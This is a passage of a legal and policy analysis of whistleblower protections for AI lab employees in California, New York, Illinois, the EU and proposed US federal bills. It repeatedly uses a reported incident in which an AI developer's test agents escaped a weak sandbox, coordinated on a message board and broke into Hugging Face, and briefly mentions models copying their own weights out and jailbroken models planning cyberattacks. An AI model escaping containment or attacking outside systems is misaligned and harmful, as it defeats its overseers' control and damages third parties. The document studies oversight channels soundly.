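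Developers might stop working with an institute that accepts complaints from their employees, but there is no good evidence of how large that risk is. Developers have reasons to keep working with the government, which buys their products and could regulate them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. It would look bad if the company then withdrew because an employee had raised a safety concern. The risk would also depend on how the institute handled complaints. A small separate team could receive them, and the testers could then ask the developer technical questions that did not reveal that anyone had complained.

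CAISI's condition in 2026 is a stronger reason for caution. The centre has no stated duty to answer a worker or investigate her report, and no deadline for doing either. Because it has stopped publishing its research, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had acted on a warning. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that closer White House control could lead officials to soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others think closer control could bring the centre more influence and money, which might help a warning reach someone with power.

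The British institute has more money, but its department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so it has some reason to avoid a quarrel with them.

Developers could make either institute safer to contact by adding a clause to their testing agreements that lets employees raise safety concerns directly with the institute and forbids the company from punishing them. A British employer could also name the institute in its own reporting procedure, so that reports to it would qualify for protection under the Act's easiest conditions. An American worker would usually have to rely on the company's promise not to punish her, so the company would need to put that promise in her employment contract, where she could enforce it.

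## The first official channels for AI warnings: California, New York, Illinois and the EU, 2024–2026

Neither institute has promised to answer a worker who writes to it. California's legislators had already tried to name recipients for AI warnings in 2024, in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. It would have protected employees who told the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking the bill's safety rules. It would also have protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that could cause mass casualties, even if their employer was breaking no law. The bill counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks as employees.

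Neither official had particular knowledge of AI. The Labor Commissioner, who could have received a warning about a biological weapon, mainly deals with wages and retaliation. An early draft of the bill had proposed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers, but legislators removed it before the final vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how people used them, but he did not criticise the whistleblower terms.

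A narrower bill, SB 53, passed a year later by 29 votes to 8 in the state Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

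### Covered employees in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (including that of affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The law's main whistleblower protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone on a safety testing team should qualify, but someone who trains models or runs the company's servers may not, even if they see the same danger. An engineer who maintained Artifactory, the package manager through which OpenAI's agents got out, would have to argue that keeping it secure counted as "addressing" the risk.

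Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, finds it unclear which employees fit the description, and quotes a critic who points out that contractors, consultants and outside auditors do not. According to LawAI, an earlier draft would have covered contractors. Limiting the class reduces the number of people who may lawfully take a company's secrets to the government, but it also excludes people who might notice what the safety team misses.

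Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, still protects employees outside the class. SB 53 confirms that they can use it to report violations of the new law, but they have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

### The catastrophe threshold

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The quoted phrase reverses the order of the adjectives in the federal test, which probably makes no difference, but the catastrophic-risk condition makes SB 53's test much narrower.

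A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things in the incident:

- Give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
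- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The tester in the biological-weapon example is now in a much better position. Her job makes her a covered employee, and the danger in her case is on the list. She would mainly have to show reasonable cause to believe that the model's help was expert-level and went beyond what was available from other public sources.

A small change to the tester's findings would remove her protection. LawAI, criticising an earlier draft of the law, imagined a model that gives very effective instructions for building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The enacted law still omits conventional explosives, so the tester could foresee hundreds of deaths and have no protected danger to report. Gantt's example is a worker who learns that some models encourage emotional attachment in users and contribute to psychotic episodes. That is plainly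 a public health problem, but it would probably fail the law's test because the injuries happen one user at a time.

The wording also creates a gap for financial disasters. An AI agent that stole $2 billion would meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, but the employee's report must concern a danger to public health or safety, and a theft may threaten neither. The employee could point out that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally.

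### A company's own promises

The protection for reporting violations may prove more useful than the protection for reporting dangers. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

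This turns a company's promises into legal duties, so an employee who sees the company break one can report a violation of law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation group METR, gives breaches of a developer's published safety policy as an example of what any California employee may report under section 1102.5. The employee does not have to belong to the safety team or show that fifty people might die.

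The weakness is that each company writes its own framework. A company that promises that trained staff will monitor every test of a hacking agent commits a violation if one test goes unmonitored, but an employee will struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate measures". Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, although they also want to impress customers and regulators.

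### The four recipients in SB 53

A covered employee may take her report to any of these recipients:

- The Attorney General of California.
- "A federal authority".
- A person with authority over her, such as her manager.
- Another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The Attorney General is the safest outside choice because SB 53 clearly protects employees who report there. They can use the office's existing whistleblower hotline, and their reports are exempt from the state's public records law. However, SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to answer or investigate, and it grants no new power to order changes when a danger breaks no law. An employee who reports such a danger is still legally protected, but the report may not lead to any action.

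SB 53 does not define "a federal authority", so it is unclear whether CAISI is one. A developer's lawyer would argue that an authority must have power over something, and that CAISI has no power over developers. The lawyer could add that other parts of the law use the wider terms "federal government" and "federal government entity", so "federal authority" should mean something narrower.

The employee has the better argument. Legislators mentioned agencies "with jurisdiction" in SB 53's rule on incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury, but did not add those words here. They also chose to protect reports of lawful dangers, and no federal agency is generally responsible for lawful dangers from frontier models. If "authority" meant only a regulator with power over the problem, employees would have almost no federal authority to take the reports that the law was written to protect.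 But no court is known to have decided the point, so she would risk her job by relying on this reading.

She can avoid the uncertainty by writing to the Attorney General and asking the office to forward her report to CAISI. The law lets the Attorney General pass employees' reports to the federal government, the Governor, the Legislature or state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

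State legislators can receive a report indirectly, but they are not on the list of permitted recipients. A member of Congress might count as a federal authority, though the phrase better fits a committee with power to demand documents. The press is not on the list under any reading.

### Remedies and secrets

An employee who suffers retaliation can go straight to court. She must show that her report contributed to her treatment, and the developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order protecting her while the case continues. The judge must consider how her treatment might frighten her colleagues, and cannot suspend the order just because the developer appeals. For someone who would otherwise wait years for a decision, as John Barnett did at Boeing, such an order may matter more than damages.

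SB 53 also bars developers from signing contracts that prevent these disclosures. It is less clear about trade secrets, and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so she should leave them out of such a report where she can. If the company sued her for disclosing trade secrets, she could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation.

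### The anonymous internal process

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation. The company must send her a monthly update on its investigation, so in practice it needs a way to contact her without knowing her name. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses.

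These intervals are minimum requirements, but they are long for AI. An OpenAI employee who reported the first escape the next morning might have received only one update before the Hugging Face break-in, and the directors might have received none. Still, a duty to tell directors addresses a failure in that incident, because the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board.

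An employee should also check who reads the anonymous reports. The ban on retaliation covers disclosures to a person with authority over her or to another covered employee who can investigate. A company lawyer or an outside hotline operator may be neither. A court would probably not let a company punish someone for using a reporting process the law requires, but the protection would be clearer if the law listed that process as a recipient.

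### The Office of Emergency Services

California created a separate route for critical safety incidents, such as theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury. Developers must report these to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, which must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

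The Office of Emergency Services is not one of SB 53's four recipients for protected reports. An employee could easily send her warning there by mistake, because the office's form is the state's official one for dangerous AI incidents and she is free to fill it in. Section 1102.5 protects her if she reports a violation, because the office is a government agency, but neither it nor SB 53 clearly protects her if she reports a danger that is lawful. If her employer fired her for using the form, her best argument would be that SB 53 allows the office to pass on "reports from covered employees", which suggests that legislators expected the office to receive them.

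### New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

New York's RAISE Act puts its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, and large developers will also have to send it regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The office can write further rules. The Attorney General enforces the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

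The RAISE Act appears to give employees no protection of its own. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described such protections in an earlier bill. But the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, reporting, violations and rulemaking, and none with a title about employees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws and mentions whistleblower protections only in California's and Illinois's.

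Section 740 of New York's Labor Law reduces the harm from this omission, because it already protects workers even if they are not on a safety team and their warning does not concern a catastrophe. The new office clearly qualifies as a "public body" under section 740, so once the RAISE Act is in force, workers will be able to send warnings protected by that section to an office responsible for frontier AI. New York may end up with a better channel than California, whose AI-specific whistleblower law has a high threshold, even though New York has no such law.

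### Illinois copies California and adds a recipient

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers do not have to publish frameworks or hire outside auditors until 2028, so staff will have fewer violations to report in the first year.

The whistleblower section of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows California's almost word for word. It covers the same narrow class of employees, sets the same catastrophe threshold and also leaves "federal authority" undefined. It requires an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates. Its main improvement is that covered employees can also report to the state's emergency management agency, which, along with the Attorney General, receives developers'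 incident reports.

Illinois, however, left out California's remedies. SB 315 forbids retaliation but rules out any private right to sue over violations of the Act, and retaliation is not among the violations for which the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The Act's confidentiality rule also cites the wrong section. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower protections are in section 20. A court might well correct such an obvious slip, but an employee worried about being identified should not have to rely on that.

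A laboratory employee in Illinois would usually do better to rely on the state's older, general whistleblower law than on SB 315, which was written for her industry and leaves the general law in place. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act, as amended by *Public Act 103-0867*, has protected an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's practice "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". She may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member. If her employer retaliates, she can sue to get her job back, with lost pay, interest, up to $10,000 in damages and a further $10,000 penalty that the company pays to her. The Attorney General can also bring a case.

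### The AI Office's secure inbox

The European Union opened its channel, a form run by the AI Office, on 24 November 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. People can use the form if they have a professional connection to a company that provides such models. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, takes this to include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies.

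The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets a whistleblower write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out her name. She can then follow the progress of her report and answer questions through a secure inbox, still without giving her name. According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells her within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers. It reports what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. None of the American recipients has made a comparable promise under the state AI laws.

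AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, is not neutral, because it had commented on drafts of the channel's policies. It acknowledged that it could not verify how the protections work in practice. AIWI also expects the channel to help people who are unsure whether they have seen anything wrong, since the office will assess even concerns that turn out to involve no breach.

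The Commission runs two other routes for complaints under the AI Act, and both require the sender's name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is for the general public, and it excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. An engineer who used it to report a dangerous model would have to give her name, and the office could not treat her message as a valid complaint.

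The AI Office differs from every American recipient in what it can do with a report. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, access models, order companies to fix problems or reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It also has staff who can understand a technical warning, with 40 of its 140 employees working on AI safety, according to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports.

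### Article 87 and the first eight months

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, but the Commission's position was that this protection would not automatically apply until 2 August 2026, eight months after the channel opened. Until then, according to Pingen, confidentiality was the main safeguard. Some workers could already claim protection if the conduct they reported also broke EU rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

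AIWI argued that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the directive therefore covered it from the start. The dispute no longer affects new reports, but it could matter a great deal to someone who lost her job over a report she made in the spring of 2026.

An employee can now report to the AI Office without telling her employer first, because the directive treats reports to EU bodies like reports to national authorities. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. If the AI Office does not act in time, or the danger is imminent, the directive's rule on public disclosure may allow her to go to the press.

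The breach requirement is also less of an obstacle than it was. Before the AI Act, a worker who knew of a dangerous but lawful model had nothing she could report under the directive. Providers of the most advanced models now have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company that ignores a serious danger of that kind is probably breaching this duty. In the most worrying cases, the EU rules therefore have a similar effect to the American test of substantial and specific danger.

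### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

The Act states these duties broadly, and companies can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance by other means.

Signatories commit to telling their workers about their whistleblower protection policy every year and making it easy to find, for example by publishing it. They also commit not to retaliate against "any person" who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The commitment covers dismissal, demotion, legal action, poor evaluations and hostile treatment.

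These terms are broader than the directive's in two ways. They cover information about a risk even if nobody has broken a rule, and they are not limited to people with European contracts. A worker would be unwise to rely on them when going to the press. The Code refers to a person "publishing or providing" information, but the words "to competent authorities" later in the same sentence seem to apply to both verbs.

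The Code's larger weakness is enforcement. These terms appear in a measure on promoting a "healthy risk culture", which sounds more like a standard for managers than a right for workers. The AI Office could treat retaliation as evidence that a company was not following the Code, but a worker who lost her job would still need a whistleblower statute or an employment contract to get it back.

### Writing to Brussels from San Francisco

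Most people who build frontier models work in the United States. AIWI confirms that they can use the AI Office's channel, but the directive's protection against retaliation applies to workers whose contracts come under EU law.

American law offers little protection to people who report to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 lists a federal authority as a recipient for reports, but not a foreign one. Section 1102.5 concerns violations of federal, state or local law, so a report that a company had breached the AI Act would qualify only if the same conduct also broke an American rule. Even then, a court might decide that an EU body is not a "government agency". The federal immunity for trade secrets covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not to the AI Office. An engineer in California who attached confidential test logs to a report could be sued as well as fired.

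AIWI suggests that some American staff could gain protection by reporting separately to the SEC, if their information shows that the company misled its shareholders. Otherwise, an American's main protection is that her employer may never learn who she is, which is weaker protection if only a few people knew about the problem. She could also hold the company to its promise under the Code, which covers "any person", though perhaps no court would enforce it.

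The AI Office is not obviously a prescribed person under British law. A Google DeepMind employee in London who reports to it would therefore probably have to meet the same conditions for legal protection as if she had told the press, unless her employer's reporting procedure names the AI Office.

### How many people have used these channels?

Little is known about how much these channels are used. The Commission's page on its whistleblower tool doesn't include the number of reports received. Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for incidents. New York's office starts reporting in 2028 and Illinois's agency in 2029, but their reports need only cover incidents.

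Even California's first figures will be hard to interpret. A low number of reports could mean that laboratories are safe, employees do not know about the hotline, or few of them meet the definition of a covered employee. The number of reports that led the state to act would be more useful, but SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to publish it.

### The engineer under each regime

In the test case, an engineer foresees that AI agents will escape from a weak sandbox. This table shows what each regime would offer her in December 2026.

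| Regime | In force? | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Whom may she tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Only a catastrophic one, and only if she is a covered employee | Her manager and the attorney general; CAISI probably; a member of Congress is uncertain; not a reporter |
| New York, section 740 | Yes; the RAISE Act's office follows in January 2027 | Yes, if substantial and specific | Her manager, the attorney general, CAISI and a member of Congress; not a reporter |
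| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | As in California | As in California, and also the state emergency agency |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific | Her manager and the attorney general; CAISI probably; a member of Congress is uncertain; not a reporter |
| EU, AI Act and directive | Yes | No, but ignoring a systemic risk may itself be a breach | Her manager and the AI Office; a reporter only under the directive's conditions |

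In California, a whistleblower's first difficulty is establishing whether her job makes her a covered employee. She probably is one if she tests models for dangerous behaviour, but if she looks after the servers, she may have to rely on section 1102.5 and find a violation.

Even if she is covered, she must show that the danger is of the right kind and size. An agent that escapes its sandbox and attacks other computers is both evading control and carrying out a cyberattack, so the kind is right. The size is harder to establish. The harm to Hugging Face was nowhere near fifty deaths or a billion dollars, so she would have to argue from what such agents could do. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through a single software flaw, disrupted hospitals across Britain, and did damage that some estimates put in the billions. Agents that can find unknown flaws by themselves might do something similar.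 Her employer would answer that these agents were only looking for the solutions to a test. She needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof, and would have had a respectable case after the first escape on 26 May. Before then, her case would have rested on a chain of predictions.

She would do better to check her company's published framework. If it promised that staff would contain and monitor agents during internal testing, a sandbox with a known way out may already violate SB 53. The decision on 27 June to let OpenAI's test continue after an alert could also be a violation if the company's framework promised a stricter response. She could report either one to the Attorney General or CAISI under section 1102.5, regardless of her job title or the number of possible deaths.

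In New York or Illinois, a whistleblower would not have to address whether an AI's escape could be catastrophic, but she would still have to connect it to public health or safety.

An engineer with a contract under EU law would have the strongest claim to report to a body that could act. The Code requires signatories to manage loss of control as one of the systemic risks, and Kodama and Chen note that signatories' security measures must guard against a model that tries to copy itself off their systems. She could anonymously describe the sandbox to the AI Office in those terms, and the office could demand the logs from OpenAI even if the tests ran in America.

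The company's best defence would be that the Act does not apply yet. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and an unreleased research model drove most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident. The engineer could reply that a provider must manage risks throughout a model's development if it intends to sell the model in Europe, and that the exclusion does not cover any model already on sale there. Nobody has tested this argument in court. The directive would protect her from dismissal even if she was wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds to think there was a breach. It would not protect her colleague in San Francisco for sending the AI Office the same report.

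## Federal bills and the missing federal recipient, 2025–2026

A federal statute could give engineers in San Francisco, New York and Chicago the same protection. Members of Congress proposed several in 2025 and 2026. Of the two main bills, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) would bar employers from punishing workers who report AI dangers, but it would not create an office with the expertise to understand those dangers. The FRONTIER Act would create such an office, but employers could still fire people for writing to it.

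### What the AWPA would let workers report

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AWPA in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to Bullock and Arnold, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the House version.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. A worker would not have to belong to a safety team, as she does under SB 53, and her employer would not have to train the largest models. She could report any of these things if she reasonably believed she had seen one:

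- A security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.
- A violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI.
- A "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The rule on security lapses doesn't require a danger to the public. An employee who found that her company guarded its model weights poorly could report that without predicting what a thief would do with them. The engineer with the weak sandbox might also use the rule if an agent could copy its own weights to an outside server where someone else could take them.

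The rule on violations covers only federal law. Gitau and colleagues point out that states are regulating AI faster than Congress, so a worker who reported that her company broke SB 53 would have no claim under the AWPA unless she also reported a security lapse or a danger.

Bullock and Arnold consider the protection for reporting dangers the most important part of the AWPA. In their example, evaluators find that a new model, once jailbroken, can plan cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds weak safeguards and releases the model. That damage is far below SB 53's billion-dollar threshold, but the AWPA has no such threshold. The bill also covers dangers to national security, which the law for federal employees does not mention. This would help the engineer, who has had trouble linking stolen passwords to a danger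 to health. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would still not cover highly speculative fears.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

A federal employee need only report a danger under the Whistleblower Protection Act, but a private worker under the AWPA would have to report that her company had not responded appropriately to one. Gitau and colleagues find no precedent for this condition in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, when nobody knows what "appropriate" means. A company could also defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

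They overstate the burden of proof a little, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the condition could be a serious problem for the first person to notice a danger. If she tells her manager the same morning, the company has not yet had time to respond, and its lawyers could argue that she reported no failure. A court might avoid that result, since the bill protects information "regarding" a violation, but she would depend on a judge reading the bill generously even though she did what most employers ask of their staff.

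In late May 2026, an OpenAI engineer who had just discovered the agents' route to the internet would have faced this difficulty. After 27 June, she could have pointed to the on-call staff's decision to let the test continue. The tester in the biological-weapon example would have an easier time, because her company knew the results and released the model anyway.

The condition usefully discourages employees from sending the government confidential details of a danger that their company is already fixing competently. Congress could keep that benefit by applying the condition only to reports sent outside the company.

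### Whom a worker could tell under the AWPA

The AWPA would protect reports to these recipients:

- "The appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General" of the United States.
- "A regulatory or law enforcement agency".
- Any member or committee of Congress.
- A supervisor.
- Anyone else working for the employer whom she reasonably believes has authority to investigate misconduct or do something about it.

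Reporters are not on the list. Bullock and Arnold add that disclosures to watchdog groups would not qualify either.

The AWPA's list of people and agencies a worker can report to is mostly modelled on section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but two small differences help workers. Section 806 protects a report to a colleague only if the colleague actually has authority over misconduct, while the AWPA would also protect a worker who reasonably but mistakenly believed the colleague had that authority. Section 806 also requires an outside agency to be "Federal", a word the AWPA omits. A state attorney general enforces the law, so would qualify on the AWPA's plain wording. Gitau and colleagues would prefer to name state officials expressly, which would remove the doubt.

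The second item doesn't require the agency to regulate AI. The AWPA would protect the engineer if she sent her warning about the sandbox to the SEC, the FTC or even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though none of them could order OpenAI to repair a sandbox just because it was dangerous. This let the bill's sponsors protect reports of AI dangers to regulators without deciding who should regulate AI.

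### Would a report to CAISI count?

CAISI's staff would understand the engineer's letter better than anyone else in the federal government, but CAISI fits the AWPA's list poorly. Her employer would argue that an office that writes voluntary guidelines is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency.

She could reply that the bill protects reports of dangers no rule forbids, and that the "appropriate" official for such a danger must be the one who knows most about it. A similar argument is fairly persuasive under SB 53, but it is weaker here because the AWPA already lets workers write to the Attorney General and every member of Congress. A court would not need to read "regulatory" beyond its ordinary meaning to make the protection useful, so a report to CAISI would probably not count.

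The same uncertainty would affect an engineer who answered questions from CAISI's testers. The AWPA protects people who assist an investigation, but only one by Congress, the Justice Department or "an appropriate regulatory or law enforcement agency".

She could instead write to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, which does regulate companies, and ask it to consult CAISI. It seems odd that the law might protect a letter to the bureau but not one to CAISI, which is in the same department and could properly understand it.

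### The Labor Department's role

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, she could usually sue in federal court and get a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. Her employer could not make her sign these rights away or force her into arbitration first.

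The AWPA borrows its complaint procedure from AIR21, the whistleblower law for airline workers, but drops the requirement that the Labor Department also inform the aviation regulator. The department would notify only the people named in the complaint, including the employer. A worker could therefore describe a dangerous test in detail and win her case without her account ever reaching anyone in government with technical knowledge of AI.

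The bill gives a worker at least three years to sue, but she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint. AIR21's 90-day limit would probably apply, so a worker who relied on the longer period and waited four months to complain could lose her claim.

Sharing confidential documents carries another risk. The AWPA protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers reports of suspected violations of law, and the AWPA does not make it illegal for a company to respond badly to a danger. If the engineer attached secret test logs to a warning about a danger that broke no other law, her employer could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and therefore not protected by the AWPA.

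Some outside testers would have no protection against the developer. Gitau and colleagues describe researchers at independent evaluation organisations who test a developer's model under an unpaid partnership. They might see that the developer was reporting its results selectively. If a researcher reported this, the developer could retaliate by refusing to work with them again, and the AWPA would not prevent it because the act restrains only an employer that pays the worker.

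### The defence bill amendment

In June 2026, PolicySoup's *H.R. 3460 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed the House version of the AWPA in committee, the stage most bills never get past. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

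They also credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors. That may be a smaller gain than it sounds, because the AWPA as introduced already covers independent contractors. The amendment could matter more if it covered contractors' employees.

Senators usually file hundreds of amendments to the defence bill and vote on only some of them, so a proposed amendment may not become part of it. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, apparently from October 2026, was still urging Congress to add rules on AI to the bill, which suggests the text was not yet final.

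In May, a House subcommittee had proposed a different AI reporting channel for the same defence bill. Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a programme for the Defense Department to track and analyse its own AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with provisions for "protected disclosures", but other details were vague. The programme might give people who work on military systems a specialised recipient for their reports, but it seems unlikely to help an engineer testing an unreleased model inside a private laboratory.

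### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a long discussion draft on AI, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have dealt with both problems.

Section 113 of the draft has the same list of recipients as the AWPA and almost the same remedies, but a different definition of what workers may report. It drops the AWPA's separate protection for reports of security lapses and limits an "AI violation" to a breach of federal law. It also adds any lawful disclosure of the kinds protected by two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. One of those paragraphs covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, regardless of how the company responds.

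This cross-reference would help the first person to notice a danger, who might have trouble under the AWPA. It would also let workers report gross mismanagement and abuse of authority, and it does not require that the matter involve AI. An employer would probably argue that the borrowed paragraphs protect only civil servants, so a private engineer cannot make a disclosure "under" them. That reading would make the cross-reference almost redundant, since civil servants already have this protection. Still, if Congress wants to protect private workers who report dangers, writing out the danger standard in full would be safer.

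The draft would also have made CAISI a much better recipient. It would have written the centre into law and let its director issue binding regulations, license the organisations that audit large developers, and order extra audits. An official with those powers is a "regulatory official" on any ordinary reading. The engineer could have written to people who understood her warning without losing her legal protection, and could reasonably have hoped that they would order an audit.

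The draft's auditing provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, but the whistleblower section had no expiry date. If the auditing provisions had expired, workers might have kept their protection but lost the reason for treating CAISI as a regulator.

### The FRONTIER Act creates an office

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. They kept the draft's core rules on overseeing frontier developers but left out its whistleblower section. Obernolte had supported whistleblower protections in both the House version of the AWPA and the draft.

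The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, responsible for frontier AI safety. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license independent verification organisations to assess the largest developers. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, so a worker might hesitate to report a company close to the White House to this official, as she might with CAISI.

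The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one the company used only internally. No agency had that power when OpenAI's agents first escaped in May 2026. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding.

These orders require an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 requires. The engineer would struggle to show that her sandbox posed such a risk, as she would in California. If the developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, the Under Secretary could more practically order an extra assessment to monitor a significant change in risk. But the bill grants no general power to demand a company's documents after an employee's tip.

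### A channel for incidents

Within 180 days of the Act becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to set up a way for a developer or any "member of the public" to report a critical safety incident confidentially. An employee could use it as a member of the public.

None of the bill's nine sections forbids an employer to punish a worker for reporting an incident. The bill also does not void confidentiality agreements that would stop her from reporting, create a complaint procedure, or give her a right to sue. The Under Secretary would have to limit access to the reports to staff who needed them, but state attorneys general could also choose to receive them. The bill exempts assessment reports from public records requests but has no matching exemption for incident reports, so keeping her name private would depend on the general exemption for personal privacy.

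The Under Secretary "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. If an employee knew that her company had given the government a misleading account and sent in a correction, nobody would be required to read it.

The channel is also unsuitable for many warnings, because it takes reports of events. A report must give the date of the incident and explain why it counts as a critical safety incident, so an engineer who foresees an escape has no date to enter. She might have had one after the first escape on 26 May 2026, because the bill counts "loss of control" of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt. But the bill does not define that phrase, and OpenAI could have argued that it had not lost control of a model it could still switch off.

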